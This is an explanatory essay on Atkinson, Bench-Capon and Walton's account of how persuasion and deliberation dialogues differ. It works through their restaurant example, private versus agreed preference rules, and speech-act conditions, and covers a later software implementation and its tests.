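# Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton on persuasion and deliberation dialogues

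## The two kinds of dialogue and the question the paper asks

Persuasion and deliberation are two kinds of dialogue in which people give each other reasons. A persuasion dialogue starts from a disagreement, and one party tries to get another to accept a claim or a proposed action. A deliberation dialogue starts from an open question about what to do, and the parties look for the option that is best for the group. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013) ask what separates the two when both are about action and use the same kinds of utterance. Their answer depends on the criteria, such as good food or low cost, that count towards an option being acceptable. To persuade someone, a speaker has to satisfy that person's private preference rule, which lists the criteria by which they judge. People who deliberate agree on one such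 rule for the whole group and use it to choose.

Katie Atkinson is a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, where Trevor Bench-Capon co-supervised her doctorate. Bench-Capon, who died in 2024, moved from philosophy to computing after six years in the British civil service, according to Atkinson's *Obituary*. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who died in 2020, published more than 50 books, most of them on how people argue in practice.

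The background to their question is the mid-1990s, when researchers were building systems out of agents, programs that get work done by sending each other messages. The messages needed a fixed meaning, so designers borrowed the idea of a speech act, a type of move in a dialogue, such as claiming, asking why or conceding. They gave each speech act a pre-condition, which must hold before an agent may use it, and a post-condition, which describes what changes afterwards. *In Memoriam Douglas N. Walton*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, takes an example from KQML, the best known language for such messages. Agent A may tell agent B that X only if A believes X and knows that B wants to know of this belief. Nobody can check from outside whether A believes X, and A can hardly be sure what B wants to know. The definition is also too narrow, since people often tell each other things the listener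 did not want to know.

Walton's work offered a way around both difficulties. A speaker who claims something is publicly committed to it for the length of the dialogue, whatever the speaker privately believes. A system can record each participant's commitments in a commitment store, and anyone can check a move against that record. The speaker also takes on a burden of proof, the obligation to support the claim to a given standard when someone challenges it. A speaker who cannot do so should give the claim up, as Walton explains in *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation* (2006).

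The type of dialogue determines what a move commits a speaker to. Two agents with different ideas of the type will apply different rules to the same words, and one may hold the other to a commitment it never made. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton add that a dishonest agent could exploit the confusion. The agents may not be able to tell the type from the wording alone. In the paper's example of three people choosing a restaurant, the persuasion and the deliberation open with the same question.

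### Six types of dialogue

The types come from *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by Walton and the Dutch philosopher Erik Krabbe, who distinguish six: persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, information-seeking, deliberation and eristic dialogue. Negotiators have competing claims on a resource and want a deal. In an inquiry, such as one after an air crash, nobody knows the answer and everyone looks for it. In information-seeking, one party lacks an answer and believes another has it. An eristic dialogue is a quarrel. These are ideal types, and most real conversations mix them, as Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney point out in *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, a 2004 Liverpool report.

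The initial situation, the collective goal and the participants' individual goals define each type of dialogue. The table gives the 2013 description of persuasion and deliberation when both concern a choice between options. The proponent argues for an option, and the opponent is a party the proponent has not yet persuaded.

| | Persuasion | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | Conflict: the parties disagree about the best option | Uncertainty: people may know what suits them individually, but they do not know what suits the group |
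| Collective goal | Agreement on the option that is best for the opponent | Agreement on the option that is best for the group as a whole |
| Individual goals | Different: the proponent wants to convince, and a cooperative opponent wants to find out whether some other option would suit them better | The same: everyone wants to find the group's best option |

An uncooperative opponent may instead defend their own favourite, or try to convert the proponent.

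The individual goal assigned to deliberators is more demanding than it used to be. *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, a 2003 paper by Greenwood (Atkinson's earlier surname), Bench-Capon and McBurney, summarises the 1995 typology and gives each deliberator's aim as simply to influence the outcome. A committee member fighting for a bigger share of the budget fits that description well enough. In the 2013 paper, every deliberator wants what is best for the group, and Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton speak of negotiation once that cooperation fails. This narrower definition accounts for some of the neatness of the contrast between persuasion and deliberation.

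### Truth, action and whose desires count

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013) hold that persuasion can concern either what to believe or what to do. They compare deliberation with action persuasion, which is persuasion about what to do, so the distinction they draw is not between belief and action.

The contrast between truth and action is sound enough for other purposes. Kock (2003), in *Multidimensionality and Non-Deductiveness in Deliberative Argumentation*, uses it to distinguish deliberative argument in general. Someone who advocates a war on Iraq makes a proposal, and a proposal, like an offer of marriage, is neither true nor false. But the contrast can't distinguish persuasion about action from deliberation dialogue, because in both the parties accept or refuse a proposal.

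Walton seems to have wavered over whether action persuasion exists. According to the 2013 paper, his *The New Dialectic* (1998) seems to exclude it. His 2006 textbook allows it, since the parties to a persuasion dialogue may disagree about whether some kind of action is a good policy. In its example, Helen and Bob argue about tipping at a dinner party, and neither changes position. Helen argues that nobody knows how much to give and that both tipper and recipient end up embarrassed. Bob answers that many students pay their tuition out of tips.

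The 1998 book looks like an exception, so calling this a change of mind between 1998 and 2006 would oversimplify. Kock quotes Walton as describing an "action type of critical discussion" as early as 1996, and Walton classes critical discussion as a form of persuasion dialogue. In the Liverpool summaries of the 1995 typology, persuasion also covers proposals for action from the start.

The tipping example also doesn't give Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton all the support they need. Helen wants Bob to agree that a practice is bad, and Bob could agree but still leave a fifteen per cent tip, whereas getting someone to come to a particular restaurant means getting them to act. Their simpler argument for calling this persuasion is that people ordinarily speak of "persuading someone to do something". They also cite work on software agents by Dignum, Dunin-Keplicz and Verbrugge (2001), in which persuasion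 can lead another agent to commit to an intention.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton replace the contrast between truth and action with a distinction from the American philosopher John Searle, the direction of fit. In theoretical reasoning, a person tries to fit their beliefs to the world, so if the two disagree, the beliefs have to change. In practical reasoning, a person tries to make the world fit their desires, so a mismatch is a reason to change the world. Inquiry has the first direction of fit, deliberation has the second, and persuasion can have either.

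Direction of fit cannot by itself separate action persuasion from deliberation, since both aim at changing the world. But it raises a question that factual disputes do not. Everyone's beliefs have to fit the same world, but each participant in a conversation has their own desires, so the question is whose desires to judge an action by. The distinction between the two dialogues rests mainly on the answer. In deliberation, no one's desires take precedence, and the group has to construct a shared set. In persuasion, the action is judged by the opponent's desires, and the opponent need not consider the proponent's at all.

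### The Debatepedia argument

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton give another, less secure reason for taking persuasion over action seriously. They list eight topics from Debatepedia, a website of public debates, including whether colleges should ban fraternities, whether governments should legalise all drugs and whether the Catholic Church should give up its ban on contraception. They class these debates as persuasion over action, although each looks like a deliberation at first because its topic is a decision about action. Their reason is that the debaters can't make the decision. Even if the debaters conclude that every college should ban fraternities, for example, no fraternity will close as a result. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton suspect that many of the stock examples in the study of argument are also persuasion over action.

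This is a test of power, while the paper's main test is whose preferences count, and the two can classify the same dialogue differently. Suppose a college president asks a panel of students for advice on fraternities. The panel cannot ban anything, but its members can still agree on what a good policy has to achieve and pick the proposal that does it best, which is deliberation in every other respect. Conversely, three colleagues with full power over where they eat may spend the whole conversation persuading one another, each insisting on their own criteria, as happens in the paper's persuasion scenario.

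The earlier literature gives the power test little support. In the 2004 report, Atkinson and colleagues define deliberation so that the action may be left to "others not present". That concerns only who carries out the action, and a board that leaves the work to its staff still has the power to decide. But the definition requires only that participants share a responsibility to decide, or at least a willingness to discuss whether they have one, and debaters on a website could meet that requirement.

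Walton and Krabbe also offered a key for identifying dialogue types, which Walton, Atkinson and colleagues reproduce in a 2010 chapter, *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*. The key starts with whether there is a conflict. If there is, and the goal is to resolve it, the dialogue is persuasion. If there is no conflict but the parties share a practical problem rather than a theoretical one, the dialogue is deliberation. None of the questions in the key is about power.

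By that criterion the fraternities debate is still persuasion, because the two sides start out opposed. It is also persuasion by the preference test, provided that readers weigh the arguments by their own standards and nobody tries to work out a standard for everyone. So Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton probably classify most of Debatepedia correctly, but the participants' lack of power doesn't justify the classification. It is at best a hint, because people who cannot decide anything have less reason to build an agreed rule.

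### From values to criteria

The idea that the opponent may judge by their own standards predates the 2013 paper. Bench-Capon, in *Agreeing to Differ* (2002), starts from disputes in which both sides have the facts and the logic right. For example, British academics want more money for universities to maintain standards, and the government does not want to raise taxes. Neither side is irrational, but they disagree about which social value matters more, the one that higher spending would promote or the one that steady taxes would.

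Following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, Bench-Capon makes the strength of an argument depend on its audience, and treats an audience as a ranking of values. Write val(A) for the value that argument A promotes. Then

A defeats B for an audience exactly when A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A).

The same attack can therefore succeed with one audience and fail with another, so a persuader has to address the audience's values, even with reasoning the persuader would not find convincing. Bench-Capon does not consider this insincere, because the persuader still believes the conclusion on other grounds.

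A clash of values need not make persuasion hopeless, because audiences that rank values differently can still accept the same arguments. Suppose argument A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks D, and D attacks A, where A and B promote one value and C and D promote another. An audience that ranks the first value higher ignores D's attack on A. It therefore accepts A, which defeats B. With B defeated, C stands and defeats D, so the audience accepts A and C. An audience with the opposite ranking ignores B's attack on C and, by the same reasoning, also accepts A and C.

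In 2003 the Liverpool group combined this with Walton and Krabbe's types. Greenwood and colleagues wanted software to support correspondence between citizens and government, and they drew up grids of what each of two parties might want at the outset. If one party wants an action and the other wants it not to happen, the result is disagreement or persuasion. If only one has a view, the other seeks a plan from them. Deliberation appears only in the cell where neither party has a preference. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton drop that restriction in their 2013 paper. Their deliberators may well have preferences, and the same three people with the same tastes take part in both example dialogues. The type of dialogue therefore depends on whether someone takes on the job of arguing for one option, not on the participants' opinions at the outset.

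The 2010 chapter came close to the final answer. Walton and colleagues observe that an argument meant to justify need only satisfy the person who makes it, one meant to convince must satisfy the person it addresses, and one meant to solve a shared problem must satisfy everybody involved. They accept that persuasion and deliberation can both be about action, and say that deliberators should not commit to any option at the start. They also accept that the best option for a group may not be the best for any of its members.

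The 2002 paper and the 2010 chapter use values where the 2013 paper uses criteria. A value is a social good, such as fairness, that an action promotes. A criterion is a feature that the parties can check an option for. Often a value is the reason for a criterion. In an example from Walton and colleagues, two people agree on the criterion that the place they go to should have good vegetarian food, one for the sake of diet and the other for ethical reasons.

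In 2013, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton mostly discuss criteria and leave the reasons for them to later work. In their basic model, a private preference rule is a list of criteria, all of which are essential. This makes the model simple enough to write as a short program and lets a group agree on a rule without first agreeing on the reasons for it. However, the model omits the ranking that was used in 2002 to decide between conflicting values.

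## How one group reaches two different choices of restaurant

In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton use an example to distinguish the two kinds of dialogue. Harry, Jane and George are in a strange city and need somewhere to eat. They can go to the Thai Palace, to La Zingara, which is Italian, or to Nosh, which serves fast food. The example has a persuasion version and a deliberation version. The restaurants and the diners' tastes are meant to be the same in both, but the group chooses the Thai Palace in the persuasion and La Zingara in the deliberation.

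The Thai Palace is far enough away that the diners would need a cab.

| Per person | Thai Palace | La Zingara | Nosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | $15 | $25 | $7 |
| Cab | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total cost** | **$25** | **$25** | **$7** |
| Journey | 10 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| Time for the meal | 60 min | 90 min | 15 min |
| **Total time** | **70 min** | **95 min** | **16 min** |

The Thai Palace and La Zingara both serve good, healthy food and have wine and atmosphere. Nosh has poor food and no wine or atmosphere. Nobody knows all of this at the start. Harry knows what a meal costs at the two more expensive restaurants and has heard a colleague praise the Thai Palace. George knows the cab fare and the price of a meal at Nosh. Jane knows that La Zingara is Italian and that her husband recommends it.

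Each diner also has a private preference rule:

- Harry accepts a restaurant if it serves Thai food.
- George accepts a restaurant if the food is good and no other good restaurant costs less.
- Jane accepts a restaurant if the food is good and healthy.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton write these rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Jane's rule is `acceptableRestaurant(X) :- quality(X,good), healthy(X)`, which means "X is an acceptable restaurant if its food is good and X is healthy".

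### The persuasion

Jane asks where they should eat. Harry proposes the Thai Palace, which makes him the proponent. His first reason is that it has Thai food. This is enough for him, but it doesn't persuade the others, because neither of them cares about the cuisine. From then on he has to argue from their criteria, which he can learn only from their objections.

George objects that the Thai Palace is quite far away. Harry can't yet tell whether he is worried about time or money. When Harry says that a colleague praised the food, George answers that Nosh is popular with students, so it must be very good. George has now revealed that he cares about quality and raised the most serious threat to Harry's proposal. If Nosh did have good food, its seven-dollar meals would undercut both rivals, and George could accept neither. Harry replies that students tend to go for cheap fast food that isn't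 very good. George doesn't dispute this, though he could, because Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton treat Harry's generalisation about students as a rule of thumb that only some people adopt.

Jane then says that the food at La Zingara is both good and healthy, so Harry learns what his restaurant has to match. He points out that Thai food has lots of vegetables. The Thai Palace now meets both of Jane's criteria, so she should accept it even though La Zingara meets them too. In a persuasion dialogue, the opponent should concede once the proponent's option meets her criteria.

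Harry still has to persuade George. He tells George that the Thai Palace is cheaper than La Zingara, but George adds the cab fare, which brings the Thai Palace to 25 dollars, the same as La Zingara. George's rule excludes a restaurant only if another good one costs less, so he gives in. If the cab cost eleven dollars, the Thai Palace would come to 26, La Zingara would be the cheapest good restaurant, and Harry would fail to persuade him.

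### The deliberation

Jane opens with the same question. This time Harry says only that "there is the Thai Palace", which puts it on the list without committing him to argue for it. (Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, dispute whether he still owes the others something for suggesting it.) George mentions Nosh and Jane mentions La Zingara in the same way.

Remarks about the restaurants now have a different purpose. When Jane says that the food at La Zingara is really good, she is suggesting good food as a criterion for the whole group. In the persuasion, the same remark told Harry that she would refuse a place without it. A suggestion enters the agreed rule once a second person endorses it, which in a group of three makes a majority:

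- Jane raises good food, and Harry endorses it by saying that the Thai Palace has very good food.
- Jane raises atmosphere, because it is a special occasion and Nosh has none. George endorses it by saying that La Zingara has atmosphere.
- Harry raises wine, and Jane endorses it, although she notes that it doesn't help them choose.
- Harry raises Thai cuisine, and nobody takes it up.

George concludes that only La Zingara and the Thai Palace have both good food and atmosphere. To break the tie, Harry suggests La Zingara because it is closer. George agrees because he doesn't want to add a cab fare to an expensive meal, and Jane agrees because she is hungry.

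Under the final agreed rule, a restaurant is therefore acceptable if it has good food, atmosphere and wine, nobody has to pay for a cab, and no other place with good food, atmosphere and wine is quicker.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton describe the endorsement as "a kind of vote", but they don't count the votes consistently. Harry says that Thai food is healthy, and Jane replies that Italian food is also very healthy. That is as much support as George gave to atmosphere, yet health is missing from the agreed rule. Adding health would change nothing here, since both remaining restaurants qualify. But the omission shows a weakness in the method, because someone who says that a restaurant has a feature may want the feature to count or may just be defending the restaurant, and the others have to guess which.

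### Is Harry compensated?

Once the diners pool their facts, the Thai Palace satisfies all three private rules. La Zingara satisfies George's and Jane's but fails Harry's, and Nosh fails all three. The cooperative dialogue therefore has the worse result by the diners' own standards, because they choose La Zingara over the one restaurant that everybody would accept. Persuasion could not have led them to La Zingara, because Harry could have refused if Jane had argued for it.

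Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton notice that Harry seems to have made a concession, but they reply that he "may be considered compensated" because the group used his suggestions of wine and distance, though nobody endorsed his suggestion about cuisine. This is not very convincing. The wine criterion excludes only Nosh, which Harry would have refused anyway. Harry loses the Thai Palace because of the distance criterion, so it is odd to count that criterion as compensation for the loss. He had some influence on the rule, but he still ends up at a restaurant he doesn't find acceptable.

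They also suggest that Harry may believe that Thai restaurants have wine and atmosphere, so that his rule includes those criteria implicitly. If wine and atmosphere are all he wants, he loses nothing at La Zingara, but then his private rule misstates his preference, because he wanted Thai food only as a way to get them. His belief alone doesn't show this, since a person can expect wine at a Thai restaurant and still go there for the curry.

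Admitting that Harry loses would be simpler, and Walton and colleagues had already allowed for that outcome in 2010. But this admission would not explain why the group's standards favour La Zingara when a restaurant acceptable to everyone is available.

The choices differ because the deliberation brings in atmosphere, wine and distance, criteria that appear in nobody's private rule. If the diners had used only the criteria in those rules, the two restaurants would have tied on quality, health and cost, and only Harry's liking for Thai food would have separated them. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton consider the late introduction of distance a strength of the example, citing Searle's view that preferences can be a product of reasoning as well as an input to it. That is plausible, since people often discover that they want to eat soon only when someone mentions a cab. But it fits poorly with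 their statement that the diners' underlying views are the same in both dialogues. Jane would rather eat sooner in the deliberation, yet she agrees to cross town without complaint in the persuasion. A defender could reply that deliberation is supposed to draw out such wants. Even so, the example is not a clean comparison, because the change of restaurant is partly due to wants that only one of the dialogues brings up.

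Procedure alone can also change a group's decision. Researchers have long recognised this in judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine their members' judgments. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two ways of deciding by majority. A group can vote on the premises and infer the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. If the diners voted directly on whether each restaurant was acceptable, the Thai Palace would get three votes, La Zingara two and Nosh none. Instead, they settle the criteria first and choose La Zingara. The parallel is loose, because people who vote on premises already agree on what follows from them, whereas the diners are still working that out.

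A cooperative group also doesn't have to build a common rule. Black and Atkinson designed a system in which software agents look for an action that each of them finds acceptable, without having to resolve their differing preferences. By that standard, the diners should go to the Thai Palace. An agreed rule gives them a shared reason for their choice, but it means overriding Harry.

### A slip in the agreed rule

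Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton define `quicker(X,Y)` to mean that Y is quicker than X, and `cheaper(X,Y)` to mean that Y is cheaper than X, but their published Prolog code mistakenly uses both terms the other way round. If the code is taken literally, George's rule selects the most expensive good restaurant, and the agreed rule selects the slowest suitable one. The first mistake does no harm in the example, because the two good restaurants cost the same. The second means that the agreed rule accepts La Zingara for the wrong reason.

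Correcting the order of the terms leaves no restaurant that satisfies the agreed rule. La Zingara fails because it takes 95 minutes in total, against 70 for the Thai Palace (100 against 80 with the journey back), and the Thai Palace fails because of the cab fare. La Zingara would pass if the rule compared only travel time, 5 minutes against 10, which is what Harry meant by "closer". The diners could also drop the comparison, since the ban on cab fares already excludes the Thai Palace. This error in the example does not affect the distinction between private and agreed rules. Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, describe a later program that reaches the same two outcomes.

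### The diner with a train to catch

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton add desirable criteria to the essential ones in their basic model. These help people choose among the options that meet every essential criterion. A diner can rank several rules by priority. George might look first for a cheap, good restaurant with wine, and settle for a cheap, good one if there is none. Each of his rules must include the essential criteria.

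In a persuasion dialogue, the proponent can challenge a claim that something is essential. If the opponent insists on quick service because the conference restarts in an hour, the proponent might show that the break lasts two hours or argue that the next session isn't worth attending. Quick service then becomes desirable rather than essential, or stops mattering.

In a deliberation, a criterion becomes essential for the whole group if one participant can defend the claim that it is essential for them. If one diner has to catch a train, everyone must go somewhere with quick service or give up on eating together. Ignoring the trip to the station, the figures above imply that a train in 80 minutes would exclude La Zingara but not the Thai Palace, and a train in an hour would leave only Nosh.

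This brings a private veto back into deliberation. Elsewhere in the example, nobody can impose a criterion without a second supporter. If Harry could have declared Thai food essential, the group would have had to go to the Thai Palace. If everyone could do this with all their criteria, the agreed rule would contain all three private rules, and deliberating would amount to persuading everybody at once.

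As a safeguard, the participant has to defend the claim. A claim about a train is easy to defend because the others can look up the timetable, but it is much less clear how someone would defend a taste. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton say that spiciness may be a good reason for one person to want Indian food and still leave another unconvinced. Presumably an allergy would be accepted as a defence and a fondness for curry wouldn't, but they don't say how to distinguish the two.

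*A lightweight formal model of two-phase democratic deliberation* (Bench-Capon and Prakken, 2010) offers a stricter test. It models public debate in which people settle the criteria before they discuss proposals. Each criterion must serve something desirable for society as a whole, not just something that some person or group wants. In the dinner example, the test would allow the traveller's train as a criterion, because the group wants to eat together and can't if one of them has to leave before the food comes. It would not allow Harry's taste for Thai food. The traveller's veto then depends on a goal the whole group shares, and it no longer applies if the others are happy to eat without the traveller. This is probably the best way to keep the train case from undermining the distinction.

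### Merging different priorities

Rules are harder to build when criteria differ in importance. Suppose two restaurants are equally good except that one is nearby and the other has quick service. In a persuasion dialogue, the proponent can try to change how the opponent ranks these criteria, for instance by pointing out that taxis are easy to find, but the opponent is free to disagree.

Numerical weights are manageable when only one person's priorities have to be satisfied. In *Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (2012), Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon imagine Wilma recommending a restaurant to Bert, who gives good quality a weight of 6, cheapness 2, a drinks licence 2 and closeness 1. Bert is standing outside Burger World, which scores 3 because it is cheap and close. Wilma tells him that the Thai Palace is cheap and good, which scores 8. Burger World would score only 5 even with a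 licence, so Bert accepts her recommendation without asking whether it has one. The paper leaves out deliberation because building a set of collective desires adds a further level of complication. In 2013, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton call agreement on numerical weights "too difficult to contemplate".

Rankings are easier to state than weights, but a group still has to combine them. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton consider a partial order consistent with everyone's ranking, and warn that it may settle too little. An example from Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, shows how little that can be. Three experts who are considering a ban on diesel cars rank four values:

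| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Economic viability | Infrastructure efficiency | Social fairness | Environmental responsibility |
| Expert 2 | Economic viability | Environmental responsibility | Social fairness | Infrastructure efficiency |
| Expert 3 | Social fairness | Environmental responsibility | Economic viability | Infrastructure efficiency |

The four values form six pairs, and the three experts agree on the order of only one pair. They all rank economic viability above infrastructure efficiency. A voting method can order the other pairs. The Borda count gives a value one point for each value below it in each expert's ranking, so economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. But the experts would first have to agree to use the Borda count, and another method may produce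 a different order.

They could instead leave the rankings alone and vote on which arguments defeat which. But Lisowski and colleagues prove that a voting method with certain natural properties can give the group a pattern of defeats that no single ranking of the values would produce. The group would then have decided which arguments win without a set of priorities to justify the decision.

Bench-Capon and Prakken let participants rank their priorities differently. In their example, citizens discuss how to reduce deaths on British roads. Compliance with speed limits conflicts with the wish for less regulation, and the citizens haven't agreed which matters more, so the model produces two acceptable sets of criteria. With the set that leaves out compliance, more speed cameras are the best option. With the other, cameras are best if people care most about saving lives at reasonable cost, and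 extra traffic police are best if they care most about compliance and civil liberties. When the arguments support more than one proposal, the citizens need some other way to choose, such as a vote. Harry, Jane and George avoid this problem only because the first tie-break suggested happens to suit all of them.

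## Rules for each move and the software that tested them

In the restaurant example, the same remark can reveal a private requirement or suggest a criterion for the group. People can usually tell which is meant from context, but software agents need explicit rules. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* therefore gives each speech act core pre-conditions and post-conditions that apply in any dialogue. Some acts also have extra conditions that differ between persuasion and deliberation.

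### The common core

The six speech acts come from Prakken's (2006) review *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, which compared systems that regulate persuasion and listed their most common moves. In his running example, Paul claims that his car is safe and Olga asks why. Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but claims that the car isn't safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause and the car's top speed is very high. Paul finally retracts his claim. The exchange uses every act on the list except the question, which asks for another participant's opinion.

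The table gives the core conditions when agent i makes the move. K(i) is the agent's private knowledge base, which holds its facts and rules, including its preference rule. C(i) is its commitment store, and *l* is any statement.

| Speech act | Pre-conditions | Post-condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *l* | i can derive *l* from K(i) and C(i); *l* is in nobody's commitment store | *l* enters C(i) |
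| Why *l* | i cannot derive *l* from K(i) and C(i); *l* is in another agent's store | None |
| Concede *l* | *l* is in another agent's store; the negation of *l* is not in C(i) | *l* enters C(i) |
| Retract *l* | *l* is in C(i); i cannot derive *l* from K(i) and its other commitments | *l* leaves C(i) |
| *l* since S | *l* is in C(i); S comes from K(i), and S together with the listener's commitments implies *l* | S enters both agents' stores |
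| Question *l* | *l* is in nobody's store; i cannot derive *l* from K(i) and C(i) | None |

A speaker may give a reason based on commitments that only the listener holds. For example, someone who likes a restaurant because it is cheap can recommend it to a lover of Thai food by saying that it serves Thai food.

Giving a reason has a stronger effect on the listener here than in Prakken's review, where it commits only the speaker, and Olga can either concede the airbag or ask why she should believe in it. Under the 2013 core, Olga is committed to the airbag as soon as Paul mentions it. She then can't ask why unless she first retracts it, because an agent may ask why only about something it is not committed to. This may suit the cooperative agents of the restaurant example, but a wary listener would be better off with the rule in Prakken's review.

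An observer can check the conditions for only one act, concede, from the commitment stores alone. The conditions for the other five depend on what the speaker can or cannot derive from private knowledge. KQML had the same problem, since its conditions also depended on what agents privately believed. Prakken says that a protocol has a public semantics if the legal moves never depend on the agents' private beliefs, and by that definition the 2013 rules don't have one. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton treat a lie as a misuse of the speech act and leave agents to find ways of coping with liars. A program that holds all the knowledge bases can enforce the rules, but agents that belong to different owners would have to trust one another to follow them.

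### How relevance separates the two dialogues

The extra conditions are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation. Grice held that cooperative speakers fit what they say to the accepted purpose of the exchange. According to his maxims, they should have adequate evidence, give as much information as the situation needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. A listener who assumes that a speaker is following the maxims can infer more than the words state, an inference Grice called a conversational implicature.

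Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton rely mainly on the maxim of relevance. When Harry is arguing for the Thai Palace and George remarks that it is quite far away, Harry can infer that distance, or something that depends on it, matters to George, because the remark would otherwise be pointless. If the purpose is to build a rule for the group, Harry should infer only that George is suggesting a criterion, which is enough to make the remark relevant. Relevance also explains why the diners can usefully tell each other things that everyone knows. Someone who mentions that the Thai Palace serves Thai food shows that cuisine may matter.

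For persuasion, let R(O) be the set of criteria in the opponent's private preference rule, and let ⊢ mean "is enough to derive". If opponent O claims that option *a* has feature *p*, the extra conditions are:

- Before: K(O) ∪ C(O) ⊢ acceptable(*a*), and *p* ∈ R(O).
- After: C(O) becomes C(O) ∪ {acceptable(*a*), *p* ∈ R(O)}.

An opponent may mention a feature of an option only if she cares about that feature and already finds the option acceptable. Mentioning it commits her to accepting the option and to using the feature as a criterion. She also commits herself to a criterion when she asks whether an option has the feature or concedes that it does. The proponent need not reveal any criteria, since only the opponent's count, but should avoid mentioning features that don't interest the opponent.

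For deliberation, let A be the set of criteria in the agreed rule. The extra conditions on "since" and "concede" are:

- Agent i says that *a* is acceptable since it has *p*. Before: K(i) ∪ C(i) ∪ {*p*(*a*)} ⊢ acceptable(*a*), and *p*(*a*) ∈ C(j) for some other agent j. After: C(i) becomes C(i) ∪ {*p* ∈ A}.
- Agent i concedes that *a* has *p*. Before: only the core conditions. After: C(i) becomes C(i) ∪ {*p* ∈ A}.

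(The published formulas put the new commitment in a store labelled O, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that the speaker takes it on.)

The requirement that another agent has already mentioned the feature formalises the need for a second supporter. Harry's tie-break meets it, because Jane had said that La Zingara was fairly close before he proposed going there for that reason. It is less clear that he meets the other requirement, which is meant to ensure that the option is acceptable to the person giving the reason. Under Harry's private rule, only Thai food is acceptable. To derive that La Zingara is acceptable, he would have to be allowed to use the agreed rule as it stands at that point.

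Jane's remark that Nosh lacks atmosphere is meant to commit her to different things in the two kinds of dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue, it commits her to having atmosphere in her private preference rule, and so to rejecting any restaurant without it. In a deliberation, it commits her only to being willing to include atmosphere in the agreed rule. If nobody takes up the suggestion, she can still agree to a restaurant without it.

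The formulas don't quite produce this contrast. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton state that a claim in deliberation has the same conditions as an opponent's claim in persuasion. Taken literally, this means Jane's remark would put atmosphere in her private rule in both dialogues. She also wouldn't be allowed to make the remark, because her private rule mentions only good and healthy food and because Nosh isn't acceptable to her. The formulas would match the explanation only if a claim in deliberation recorded a candidate for the agreed rule. In the published formulas, the two dialogues differ mostly in "since" and "concede".

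### What went wrong when the rules became a program

Kirchev and colleagues turned the 2013 rules into a program, Diners' Discourse, which generates a persuasion dialogue and a deliberation dialogue about the same restaurants and shows them side by side. They had to change the rules before the program could reproduce the paper's example dialogues.

One difficulty was the extra condition on claims, which stops agents from objecting to options they reject. For example, when George first remarks on the Thai Palace, he knows how far away it is and what the cab costs, but nothing about its food. His private rule requires good food, so he can't derive that the Thai Palace is acceptable, and under the 2013 rule he can't say that it is far away. If he said so anyway, the post-condition would commit him to finding the Thai Palace acceptable, which is what Harry wants him to concede.

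This applies to every opponent, not just George. Persuasion is needed only while the opponent cannot derive that the proponent's option is acceptable, and throughout that time the rule forbids the opponent to make any claim about that option. Opponents could praise a rival option, as Jane does with La Zingara, or ask questions, but they could not state an objection.

Kirchev and colleagues relaxed the condition so that agents can also make claims about the restaurant they initially preferred, even if they don't find it fully acceptable. They then added a speech act called "counterclaim" for objecting to an option that the speaker doesn't accept. George's remark about distance becomes a counterclaim, and he can go on to speak up for Nosh, his initial preference. (His claim that Nosh is very good has a further problem, which the relaxed condition doesn't address. The core requires him to be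 able to show that the food is good, and he can't, because he has no information that students are trustworthy judges.)

The other difficulty was that "since" had two uses in deliberation. In most dialogues it supports an earlier claim. The 2013 deliberation rules also use it to move a criterion into the agreed rule, so an agent could not justify a claim without changing what the group was looking for. When Harry says that Thai food is healthy because it has lots of vegetables, he is defending a claim about health, not proposing that the group choose restaurants by their vegetables. Kirchev and colleagues kept "since" for justification and added "concede-since" for moving an already proposed criterion into the agreed rule.

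These repairs to the rules preserve the distinction between private and agreed criteria. If anything, "concede-since" makes the distinction clearer, because adopting a criterion for the group is now a separate act that the others can recognise. But the repairs also show that Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton had not checked their formal conditions closely enough against their example.

### How far the tests go

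Kirchev and colleagues wrote 125 unit tests, short automatic checks on individual parts of the code. For each pre-condition, one test used the speech act legally and another used it illegally to check that the program raised an error. For each post-condition, one test checked that the commitment stores changed as they should. The program passed all 125 tests in just over a second.

Kirchev and colleagues conclude that any dialogue the protocols produce is valid by their expectations of persuasion and deliberation. The tests support only the narrower conclusion that the code follows the conditions as written, not that the conditions are right. A faithful implementation of the 2013 claim rule could have passed the same kind of test and still left George unable to object. Trying to make the example run was the most informative part of the exercise.

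The generated dialogues also end in the same choices of restaurant as the originals, but this is weak evidence that agents would reach those outcomes if they chose their own speech acts, because the program follows predefined sequences. Users can rename the diners and restaurants and choose from a limited range of cuisines and drinks, but they can't change the scenario or the structure of the diners' tastes. The program's main purpose is to teach people the difference between the two dialogues, but Kirchev and colleagues report no study of whether users learn it.

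### What a system for both dialogues needs

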